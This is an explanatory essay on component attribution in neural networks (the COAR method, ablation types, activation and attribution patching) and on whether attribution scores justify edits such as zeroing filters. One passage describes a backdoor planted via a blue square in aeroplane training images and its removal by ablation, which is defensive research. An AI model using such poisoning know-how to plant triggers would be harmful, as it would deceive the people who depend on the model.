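# Does accurate attribution of predictions to model components justify targeted edits?

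## Components, ablation, attribution and editing

Component attribution explains what a neural network does by scoring its parts. Each score estimates how much switching off that part would change a given prediction. Researchers developed these scores to understand models, but if the scores show which parts produce a mistake, they might also show which parts to change to correct it. Researchers disagree about whether they do, partly because they use the same terms for different things.

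### Networks as graphs of components

A neural network is a long calculation that uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are intermediate results that the network computes anew for each input. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) describes this calculation as a graph. Each node with its own weights is a component, which does something fairly simple with the results of earlier nodes and passes its own result on.

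Researchers choose how finely to divide a model into components, which can be large blocks, the smaller units inside those blocks, or single weights. Shah and colleagues divided a small image classifier into 2,306 components, each a convolution filter, and a larger model of a different design into 82,944 components, each a row of a weight matrix.

A convolution filter is a small grid of weights that an image classifier slides across a picture. At each position, the classifier multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products, which yields a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour. Later filters take the earlier filters' maps as input and can respond to a wheel or fur.

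Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it, but the stream itself does no computing.

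Two sorts of parts do the adding. Attention heads move information from one token to another, so that a verb, say, can take account of its subject. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each token separately. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write the attention half of a layer, leaving out some rescaling, as

r′ = r + W₁o₁ + W₂o₂ + … + W_H o_H

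where r is the stream before the layer, r′ the stream after it, o_h the output of head h, and W_h the matrix that converts this output into the stream's terms. An MLP layer comes apart in a similar way. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, splits it into units, or neurons, each with one row of weights that decides which inputs drive it and one column that decides what it writes once driven. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads and 3,072 such units in each.

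Because a layer's output is a sum, removing one head's term leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged. But later layers use that output, so removing a head in layer 3 changes the input to everything after it. Two components may therefore interact, meaning that the effect of ablating both differs from the sum of their separate effects.

### Ablation

Ablating a component means switching it off, by replacing its value with another, to see what changes. Zero ablation sets either the component's weights (as Shah and colleagues do with filters) or its output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some set of inputs. Noise ablation adds random numbers to the output, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input.

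The choice between zero and mean ablation makes a large difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think zero is a component's resting state. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into a steady average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output does harm. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the input. It may also "spoof" the rest of the network by passing on false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or unlike anything in the training data. To isolate the harm from deletion, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested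 this optimal ablation on GPT-2 small with sentences that end in one of two names. For the median component, it did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage under zero ablation came from the choice of zero rather than from the deletion. Mean ablation isn't always less damaging than zero ablation, though. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in convolutional networks, zeroing a filter's map did much less harm than setting it to its mean.

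Spoofing contaminates an explanation of a model, but when someone edits the model by zeroing components, spoofing is part of the edit's effect, and a good attribution should predict it. Shah and colleagues take this second view, granting that ablation does not really remove a component and trying to predict the full effect of the disturbance, including any spoofing.

An ablation can also miss the component it targets. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed all its heads together. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

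### Activation patching and attribution patching

Even a correct ablation is blunt. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the fact that the text is English, that the sentence is about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and an ablation may upset any of these. Activation patching is more selective, because it copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the procedure:

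1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
4. See how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for every activation of interest.

If the answer changes, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. What the test can find depends on the pair of prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the language.

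The result also depends on the direction in which values are copied. Researchers often have a "clean" prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a "corrupted" one, on which it doesn't. Copying a component's clean values into the corrupted run tests whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying its corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the model needs it. The two tests can give opposite answers. For example, if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still produces it.

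All this takes a separate run for every component and every prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, is a shortcut through calculus. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set the two side by side. Let a be an activation, a + δ its replacement, and M the output as a function of that activation. Then

activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a)

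attribution patching estimates it as ∇M(a) · δ

where ∇M(a), the gradient, says how fast the output changes as one nudges each number in a. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the step that computes gradients) give the estimates for every component at once. By Nanda's rough calculation, for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, that is about 30,000 times faster.

Attribution patching introduces error because it approximates a curve with a straight line. Nanda found the estimates decent for small pieces, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates with measurements for the connections between components and found a fairly weak match (R² = 0.27). The estimates tended to be about twice the measured values. Zhang and Wang trace most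 of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and hardly any to the patched component itself. Adding the next term of the approximation, which captures the curvature of that response, cut the error by up to 82% on an eight-billion-parameter model.

The errors are also concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so a few exact measurements can correct much of it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang also caution that accurate estimates for individual components do not imply accurate predictions when many components are changed together, which is important for editing.

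### From scores to edits

A component attribution, as Shah and colleagues define it, has to predict the effect of ablating several components together. It assigns each component a score, and the scores of the remaining components, plus a constant, estimate the model's output. Suppose a classifier mistakes a pen for a keyboard, and the output is the margin, which is the classifier's score for the right label minus its highest score for a wrong one. The margin is −1, filter A has an attribution score of −2, and filter B has one of +0.5. Ablating A should then raise the margin to +1, which corrects the mistake, and ablating both should raise it to +0.5. The attribution is faithful, or accurate, if predictions like these match the measured results of ablations that were not used to fit the scores. COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues, fits the scores to the results of many random ablations.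 One could also ablate each component alone and add up the effects, which is similar to activation patching, but then any interaction between components would cause an error in the prediction.

Localization is a looser term than attribution. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use it for identifying the components responsible for a behaviour, by any method. One method is activation patching. Another, which Wang and Veitch examine, trains a small classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and keeps the heads where the classifier does best. This identifies heads whose outputs can be used to tell whether an answer is true. It doesn't predict what happens when one of those heads is ablated, so it is a localization but not an attribution.

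An edit is a lasting change to the model. It should change behaviour on some inputs (the target examples) but not on others (the reference examples), and any unintended change is a side effect. Suppose an attacker has planted a blue square in training photographs of aeroplanes, and the classifier now calls anything with a blue square an aeroplane. Permanently zeroing the filters that carry the square's influence is an ablation edit. Changing the weights of an MLP layer so that a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" is a rewriting edit. The new weights may come from a formula, as in the fact-editing method ROME, or from further training restricted to the chosen components, as in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). Rewriting gives the editor much more freedom than ablation, because the editor chooses what to put in the components as well as which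 components to change.

### Four claims and three positions

"Accurate attribution justifies targeted edits" can mean at least four things, each asking for more than the one before:

1. The edit changes the target examples as the attribution predicted.
2. It leaves other behaviour alone.
3. It works better at the chosen components than it would elsewhere.
4. The attribution also guides edits other than ablation.

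When an edit ablates components, faithful attributions are strong but not conclusive evidence that the target will change as predicted. Attributions are faithful if they accurately predict the effects of ablations, but Shah and colleagues test their scores on components ablated at random, whereas an editor chooses those with the most extreme scores.

Their definition of a successful edit separately requires that it spare other behaviour. The average change in output must be at least a threshold δ on target examples and at most a small amount ε on reference examples. Attributions for the reference examples help to meet the second condition, but only for the kinds of example that somebody thought to include. Oskin adds that neither figure means much alone, because any edit will change the target outputs if made strong enough and spare the others if made weak enough.

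An edit could pass both tests even if the attribution contributed nothing to its success. Hase and colleagues observe that a successful edit at the chosen place doesn't show that the place was necessary or the best one available. Testing this requires a random control, in which the same edit is made at randomly chosen components. Huang ran the equivalent for ablation effects, on a task where GPT-2 small repeats a sequence of words. Switching off one of the five top-scoring heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for heads drawn at random from the whole model and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. Huang could not establish whether the five heads mattered more to copying than to the model's working in general.

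A fair control is harder to build for rewriting edits, because a poor editing method can make a good location look bad. Wang and Veitch therefore argue for comparing the best edit one can find at each location.

Accurate attribution gives the least support to edits other than ablation. An attribution estimates the effect of ablating a component, whereas a rewriting edit makes the component produce something new. Shah and colleagues do not claim that their attributions justify such edits. They say that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and they leave combining their scores with further training to future work.

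One view is that attribution and editing are the same question asked in opposite directions, so scores that predict ablations well can be used to choose which components to ablate. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to attention heads. Hase and colleagues hold that knowing where a model stores a fact does not tell an editor where to rewrite it. These two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the first concerns ablation edits and the second concerns rewriting edits, and they use different localization methods. Guo and colleagues hold that localization helps an edit if it finds the components that look up a fact, but helps little if it only traces which components affect the output.

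## How a linear model is fitted to predict ablations

In July 2024, Shah and colleagues presented COAR (component attribution via regression) at the International Conference on Machine Learning and concluded that "accurate component attribution alone can directly inform model editing". How far that conclusion holds depends first on how accurate the attributions are.

### The regression

COAR treats a network as a box with one switch per component. Take one input z, say a photograph with its right label, and let f(z, S) be the network's output on z when the components in the set S are off. Even a small network has far too many possible sets to try them all, so COAR tries a random sample and fits a simple formula to the results:

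1. Pick a random set S of a fixed size, such as 10% of all components, set their weights to zero and run the network on z.
2. Record the correct-class margin: the right label's logit (the classifier's raw score for a label) minus the highest wrong one. It is positive when the network is right.
3. Repeat this m times, with a fresh random set each time.
4. Find the scores w and the constant b that minimise the total squared error over all the runs:

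Σₖ ( b + Σ_{i not in Sₖ} wᵢ − f(z, Sₖ) )²

5. Draw new random sets that the regression has not seen, predict the margin for each as b plus the scores of the components still on, and compute the correlation between predicted and measured margins.

The fit is an ordinary linear regression with one on/off variable per component. Each input has its own regression, so a filter's score can be positive for one photograph and negative for another. A component's score is roughly the average margin in runs with it on minus the average margin in runs with it off. The score therefore describes the component's typical effect across thousands of partly ablated copies of the network, which can differ from its effect in the intact network.

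Shah and colleagues ran this on three image classifiers: two ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads a picture as a grid of patches. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied.

| Network | Images | Components | Off in each run | Runs | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
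| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% (about 231) | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% (1,136) | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% (about 4,147) | 200,000 | 2.4 |

The share of components switched off in each run needs to be large enough to show much about how they combine, but small enough that the network still resembles the original. Switching off 15% of the filters, for example, badly hurt the accuracy of the ResNets, though not of the ViT.

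Most of the compute goes to the runs, but COAR can use fewer of them. On CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the runs lowered the correlation only from 0.7 to 0.65. On ImageNet, with a fifth of the runs (20,000, fewer than the number of filters to score), COAR still predicted better than any alternative Shah and colleagues tried.

### How good the predictions are

On the ResNet-50, with 5% of filters off, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins. The best alternative reached 0.34. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a linear prediction accounts for, so COAR explains about 42% of the difference between one random ablation and another, and the alternative about 12%. (These are rough figures, since 0.65 and 0.34 are averages over many images.)

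That is a big improvement, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. A network with the same filters off gives the same margin every time, so measurement noise can't be the reason. Either the regression had too few runs to estimate the scores precisely, or the filters interact in ways that a sum of scores can't capture. On CIFAR-10, interactions seem to account for more of the unexplained variation, because Shah and colleagues lost little accuracy when they discarded four fifths of the runs.

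The predictions slowly get worse as the ablations grow beyond the size used for fitting. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 with 10% of filters ablated, 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%, so the share of variance explained fell from 55% to 46%.

COAR also works in other setups. On CIFAR-10's training images and on corrupted versions of its test images, the correlations averaged between 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation was 0.7 for a ResNet-50 that classifies chest X-rays, where COAR predicted the logit for an enlarged heart instead of the margin. It was 0.65 for a small vision transformer and 0.85 for a one-layer network. This difference would be expected if much of the error comes from later layers responding to ablations in earlier ones.

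Correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the measurements, but not whether they are all too high or too spread out. An editor who wants to move a margin from −1 to above zero needs to know the actual size of the change. COAR's design makes this harder to check, because every run switches off the same number of components. Adding 0.01 to every score and lowering b to compensate would leave the predictions unchanged for every run in the data, but would shift them for an ablation of any other size. So the data show which components matter more than others, but the overall level of the scores depends partly on which of the equally good fits the regression software returns.

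### Why single ablations and gradients do worse

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, sorts component attribution into methods that disturb components and watch the output, methods that use gradients, and methods that fit a linear model. COAR is of the last kind. Shah and colleagues compared it with four others:

- Leave-one-out ablates each component alone and records how far the margin falls: wᵢ = f(z, nothing off) − f(z, only i off).
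- Gradient-times-parameter estimates that fall from the gradient, without doing the ablation.
- Neuron conductance and internal influence adapt integrated gradients, a method for scoring the pixels of an input, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

Leave-one-out and gradient-times-parameter resemble activation patching and attribution patching, but change weights instead of activations. Leave-one-out had a correlation of 0.34 on the ResNet-50. Neuron conductance and internal influence had low correlations in all three setups.

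Leave-one-out does badly because it measures the effect of losing one filter while the other 22,719 still work, and the test switches off 1,136 at once. Its measurement of each single effect is exact, but those effects can miss what happens when several filters are lost together. Suppose that either of two filters, A and B, is enough to keep the margin at 2, and the margin drops to 0 only when both are off. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero and predicts that the margin will stay at 2 when both are ablated.

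COAR's random runs sometimes turn off both A and B, so the regression includes the resulting drop in margin. If each filter is off in half the runs, both get a score of 1. The predicted margins are then 2.5 with both on, 1.5 with one off and 0.5 with both off. Each prediction is wrong by half a point, but their correlation with the true margins is 0.82.

If each filter is off in only 5% of runs, the two are rarely off together, and the scores shrink to about 0.1. COAR's scores therefore depend on how much of the network is ablated during fitting. On the ResNet-50, scores fitted with 5% ablations predicted small ablations better, and scores fitted with 10% ablations predicted large ones better. This matters for editing because edits are usually much smaller than the test ablations. Shah and colleagues' smallest edit zeroes three filters. With so few off, most backups still work, and leave-one-out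 should do better than its score of 0.34.

Such backups exist in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for attention heads that take over when the main heads for a task are removed. It measures the effect of each of 141 candidate heads twice, once with the three main heads working and once with them removed, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking put a true backup above another head about 94% of the time. Ranking the candidates only by their effect with the main heads removed did so 76% of the time.

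Gradient scores have the same problem with backups, and they add further error because they only estimate the effects of single ablations. Zhang and Wang checked attribution patching on the five heads with the largest true effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, the estimate for one head that detects repeated words was less than a quarter of its true effect, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th.

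Zhang and Wang's correction for curvature fixes much of this, but only for one component at a time. When several components change together, each pair adds its own term, and the number of calculations needed to compute these terms grows with the square of the number of components. COAR doesn't compute them either, but its scores include their average effect because other components were already ablated in every run.

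### Language models

Shah and colleagues also tried COAR on two language models, without changing the method. For GPT-2 they used TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic children's stories, and treated predicting each next token as a classification problem with every token in the vocabulary as a possible label. The output was the average margin over a story's tokens. They divided the model into 64,512 rows of weights and fitted scores for 1,000 stories from 200,000 runs with 2.5% of the rows off. On unseen ablations of that size, the average correlation was 0.85. It rose to 0.89 with 1% off and fell to 0.83 with 5% off.

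Shah and colleagues also tested Phi-2, a larger model from Microsoft, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. They grouped its weight rows into blocks of ten to keep the number of components down to 55,552. The correlations were lower here, at 0.66 with 1% or 2.5% of components ablated and 0.58 with 5% ablated.

That is about 72% of the variation explained for GPT-2 and 44% for Phi-2, at the size used for fitting. The tasks differ, the blocks are coarser, and Phi-2 had half as many runs, so the gap isn't enough to conclude that larger language models are less predictable. Averaging over a whole story probably also helps GPT-2, since quirks at individual tokens partly cancel out. Shah and colleagues call these results preliminary. They report no leave-one-out or gradient scores for either model, so the evidence that COAR outperforms those methods comes only from image classifiers.

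### Ablation is not removal

As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, COAR predicts the full effect of an ablation, including any disturbance beyond the loss of the component itself. Each score therefore depends on both the component and the ablation method.

To test how much the ablation method matters, the researchers halved the activations of the chosen filters in the ResNet-18 instead of zeroing them. The correlations stayed above 0.75 for most ablation sizes between 1% and 40% of the network, a far wider range than zeroing allows. The scores also closely resembled those from zeroing and predicted the results of zeroing. This is some reassurance that the method matters little, but halving and zeroing both move a filter's output toward zero and differ only in how far. Replacing the output with its average, or with its value on some other input, moves it toward a different value.

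The choice of ablation matters more there. Li and Janson ranked GPT-2's attention heads and MLP layers by importance under several ablations. They compared the rankings with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, and so disturbs little besides the names. The zero-ablation ranking had a correlation of only 0.59 with this reference, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for their own optimal ablation.

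No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than optimal ablation. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

The number of components ablated also matters. When Oskin removed a few components, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When he kept only those few and ablated all the others, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resample ablation. Zero ablation only looked best because it also deleted the components that had opposed the prediction.

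The choice of ablation can change which attribution methods perform well. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which components to keep by training on the interventions, and it did well both when the discarded components were given values from another input and when they were set to zero. Gradient methods that performed well in the first case did much worse in the second.

An editor who means to zero components should therefore fit the scores to zero ablations.

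### Later methods

COAR's weaknesses are that it needs many runs and that it can only predict the effect of an ablation by adding up separate scores for each component. Unlike a sum of scores, a decision tree can represent cases where component A matters only if component B is off. Shah and colleagues suggested decision trees as one way around this limit, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and then uses them to identify the combinations that matter most.

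Most of Butler and colleagues' tests hide words or image patches from a model instead of ablating its components. In those tests, the trees predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear fit. In one experiment they switched off attention heads in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with 96 candidate heads at a time, and the trees chose better heads to keep than a linear fit to the same 5,000 runs. This is evidence that interactions matter when choosing a set of components, but the experiment measured the pruned model's accuracy, not how well the trees predict unseen ablations.

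Trees work best when large combinations build on smaller ones that also matter. In simulations without that structure they did poorly.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the compute that attribution requires. COAR fits a new linear model for each input, whereas *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a single function that produces scores for any new input. Training takes a lot of compute, but each attribution afterwards takes little. However, the function scores the words of a prompt, and we can't assume the same approach would work for tens of thousands of filters.

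*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) computes its scores without ablations. It estimates how strongly each component drives the attention heads and MLP layers after it, then checks the estimates by cutting that connection and measuring how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. Within a layer, the scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.72 to 0.96, on Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These figures look better than COAR's, but the task is easier because the scores rank components within one layer by their average effect over many texts, while COAR predicts the margin on one particular input when hundreds of components across the network are ablated.

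Zhang and colleagues measure a small sample of neurons exactly and shift the gradient estimates for all the others by the sample's median error. They do this because gradient estimates, which take little computation, tend to err in the same direction within a single prompt. On a model with 32 billion parameters, they measured about 1% of the neurons in each layer they tested, and the error was 14% to 18% lower than if they had spent the same computing time checking the largest estimates. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts is riskier. It cut the error in average effects by more than three quarters on a factual task, but on another task it raised the error by 52% for one of the two models.

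## The case that accurate attributions are enough to edit by

COAR predicts what a network will do once a given set of components is off. An editor has the opposite problem: the wanted result is given and the set is missing. For an ablation edit the step from one to the other is short, because the edit is exactly the kind of change the scores estimate, and Shah and colleagues take it with simple arithmetic. According to a linear attribution, ablating a set S changes the margin by

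−Σ_{i in S} wᵢ

so the k components whose removal should raise the margin most are simply the k with the lowest scores. There are about two trillion ways to choose 3 filters from the 22,720 in the ResNet-50, and about 10³⁰ ways to choose 8, but the editor only has to sort a list. A formula with interactions would offer no such shortcut.

Choosing a set of components also requires less precision from the scores than predicting the exact effect of editing it. For a single image, the uncertain overall level of COAR's scores doesn't affect which components score lowest. The editor can easily find mistakes by zeroing the chosen filters and measuring what happens, and doesn't need to know what any of the filters does.

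### The definition and the procedure

Shah and colleagues call an edit effective if it changes the output by at least δ on average over the target examples and by at most ε over the reference examples. The change for an example z is |f(z, S) − f(z, ∅)|, where S is the set of ablated components and ∅ means that no components are ablated.

The absolute values make the reference condition strict, since a gain on one image can't cancel a loss on another, though it can in the average margins and accuracies that the experiments mostly report. The absolute values also make the target condition oddly loose, because an edit that pushed a wrong answer further from the right one would satisfy it too. The procedure therefore has to set the direction of the change.

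That procedure is COAR-EDIT:

1. Fit a COAR attribution to each target example and each reference example.
2. For each component i, compare its scores on the target set T and the reference set R:

τᵢ = ( μᵢ(T) − μᵢ(R) ) / √( σᵢ²(T)/|T| + σᵢ²(R)/|R| )

where μᵢ is the component's mean score over a set, σᵢ² is the variance of those scores, and |T| and |R| are the numbers of examples.

3. To raise the target margins, zero the k components with the most negative τ. To lower them, zero the k with the most positive. Choose k by trying several values on held-out data.

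This τ is the statistic of the two-sample t-test, which checks whether two groups have the same mean. A strongly negative value means the component consistently lowers the model's output more on the target examples than on the reference examples. Dividing by the spread keeps out components whose scores vary widely from image to image.

The statistic measures only the difference between the two means, though, while the definition has a separate condition for each set. Suppose filter A scores −2 on the targets and 0 on the references, and filter B scores 0 on the targets and +2 on the references. With equal spread they get the same τ, so the ranking doesn't distinguish them. Ablating A raises the target margins by 2 and leaves the reference margins alone, which is what the editor wants. Ablating B leaves the target margins unchanged and lowers the reference margins by 2. A check on held-out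 images should reveal this damage.

### Five editing tasks

Shah and colleagues tried COAR-EDIT on five tasks, one of them with two datasets. All the edits zero 1% of the network or less.

| Task | Network | Components zeroed | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one image | ResNet-50 | 3 (0.01%) in the example shown | wrong to right | median loss of at most 0.2% across all such edits |
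| Forget "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50 | 8 (0.04%) | 66% to 20% | unchanged |
| Help the worst group, Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 210 (0.9%) | 64% to 83% | no loss |
| Help the worst group, CelebA | ResNet-50 | 26 (0.1%) | 47% to 85% | 5% loss on the whole test set |
| Disable a backdoor | ResNet-18 | 25 (1%) | 37% to 84% | loss of about 1% |
| Resist misleading text | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 (0.4%) | 51% to 89% | unchanged |

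To correct a single error, the target set is one misclassified ImageNet photograph and the reference set is 50 random ones. In the example shown, zeroing three filters changed the classifier's answer from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen", and the average margin over the training and validation images stayed the same. But some individual margins changed a lot, by as much as +3.6 and −5.4, mostly on pictures with pen-like objects.

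The researchers then corrected the network's prediction on every misclassified validation image in this way, starting from the original network each time. The median edit lowered accuracy from 86.09% to 85.93% on the training set and from 75.36% to 75.18% on the validation set. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so a loss of 0.18 points means about 90 more wrong answers for an edit meant to correct one. The experiment shows that zeroing a few filters can steer a large classifier's prediction on a chosen image, but such edits would be a poor way to make the classifier more accurate overall.

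The filters that COAR-EDIT picks for these repairs lie mostly near the output, and more than a quarter come from three layers in the network's last stage. Few layers follow a late filter, so ablating it can change little of the later computation, which may help to explain why adding up separate scores works here. Conversely, zeroing the filters with the most positive τ made the network misclassify images it had classified correctly.

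To make a model forget the class "chain-link fence", COAR-EDIT used ten photographs of such fences and 50 random images to find eight filters to remove. Removing them lowered accuracy on that class by 46 points and left accuracy on the other classes about the same. The edit also worked on other kinds of pictures, though the drops were a little over half as large. Accuracy on the class fell from 54.9% to 27.5% on a set of sketches, and from 70.3% to 42.9% on artificially varied images, which show objects in settings such as in water or at dusk. Average accuracy over all classes didn't change on either set. Shah and colleagues got similar results for folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers, removing 15 filters for each.

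A classifier can do well on average by relying on a shortcut that fails for a minority of images. The Waterbirds benchmark was built to provoke this failure by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, so a classifier that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds over land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, classifiers trained to recognise blond hair do badly on blond men, who are rare in the training data.

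Ten target images were enough for Waterbirds and 20 for CelebA, with an equal number of reference images from the other groups. The gains are comparable to those from methods that retrain a model specifically to improve accuracy on its worst group. The effect on overall accuracy differed between the datasets. On CelebA, average accuracy over the groups rose from 84% to 90%, but accuracy on the whole test set fell by 5% because the common groups count for more there. The method also needs some group labels, because the researchers chose k by tracking accuracy for the worst group on a validation set.

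The blue square on aeroplane pictures was a backdoor in a real experiment. The researchers added it to half of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. Adding the square to test images cut the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%. COAR-EDIT compared at most ten images with and without the square and selected 25 filters to set to zero. Accuracy on images with the square rose to 84%. The correlation between the network's outputs on the two versions of an image rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so the edit removed most of the square's influence rather than only changing predictions in borderline cases. This is the cleanest of the five results, but it depends on knowing the trigger, because an editor who didn't know about the square couldn't have made the pairs.

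CLIP classifies a picture by matching it to written descriptions, and words in the picture can mislead it. For example, it classifies a heater with "taxi" written on it as a taxi. On 180 pictures of household objects, such text cut accuracy from 95% to about 50%. For this network, COAR's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with the margins measured with 3% of the components turned off. The researchers pasted text onto the pictures digitally and used at most 25 pairs of original and altered pictures to find the edit. The edit also raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on photographs with real labels, which is good evidence that it reduced the influence of text in general and not just of pasted text.

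### The missing comparison

These results show that edits chosen with COAR's scores can work. Showing that they work because the scores are accurate would require a comparison with edits chosen from less accurate scores, which Shah and colleagues don't report. They didn't run COAR-EDIT with leave-one-out or gradient scores, and they didn't zero equal numbers of random components.

Most of the results are unlikely to be luck. Zeroing a random 1% of the filters in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lowers its accuracy only slightly, while the backdoor edit, at about the same size, raised accuracy on images with the blue square by 47 points. Zeroing eight random filters would also be unlikely to ruin accuracy on one ImageNet class while leaving the rest intact.

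It is much less clear whether the editor needed COAR. Leave-one-out should do better on edits this small than on large random ablations, and even on those, COAR's lead was large on the ResNet-50 but smaller on the ViT, where leave-one-out had a correlation of 0.65 against COAR's 0.76 with 5% of components off. If the quality of an edit depends on accuracy on random ablations, replacing COAR with leave-one-out should worsen edits to the ResNet-50 much more than edits to a ViT, which would be fairly easy to test. Leave-one-out also needs less than a quarter as many runs on the ResNet-50, so an editor would have good reason to prefer it if its edits were as good.

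### Limits, and a reply to the sceptics

Shah and colleagues describe the edits as a proof of concept, meant to test whether the scores have a practical use and whether one can edit large models without gradient information. They grant that zeroing is a coarse tool. A zeroed filter is off for every input, including those where it was useful, and the editor can't weaken it slightly or change what it does. Smaller components would allow finer edits, but scoring them would take more runs.

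They also discuss the finding by Hase and colleagues that locating a fact in a language model doesn't help to change it. They accept that the question is contested, and they count their own results as evidence that localization can help. They suggest that whether it helps depends on how well the localization method captures causal effects and on how hard the edit is.

That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the five tasks don't test it. They all use the same attribution method, so they can't show what happens when causal accuracy varies. All five also suit ablation. A blue square, a background or a written word leads the network towards a wrong answer, and zeroing the right filters reduces that effect. Forgetting a class only requires damage in the right place, whereas Hase and colleagues were rewriting facts.

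### Pruning unwanted behaviour out of other models

The edits above are all to image classifiers. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) extends the linear approach to image generators, citing COAR's results to justify the approximation. It treats every weight as a component and estimates how much each contributes to generating a given concept.

In language models, this kind of correction mostly goes by the name of pruning, which means zeroing weights or neurons, usually to make a model smaller. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use it to remove behaviour. They take their scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and divides it among the neurons, layer by layer, going backwards. If neuron j received a total input of z_j,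 of which z_ij came from neuron i, then i gets that share of j's relevance:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

This takes one forward and one backward pass, while COAR needs tens of thousands of runs. But the scores divide up the intact model's output and aren't fitted to ablations. Hatefi and colleagues don't check whether sums of these scores predict the size of an ablation's effect.

One way to correct a model is to score each component on ordinary web text and on prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour, subtract the second score from the first, and prune the components with the lowest results. In a version of the language model OPT with 125 million parameters, pruning 100 neurons (about 0.3% of the total) made replies to 93 prompts clearly less toxic on average, though the effect varied from prompt to prompt. Pruning about 7,000 single weights (0.03%) reduced repetition. In the best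 cases, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, hardly changed.

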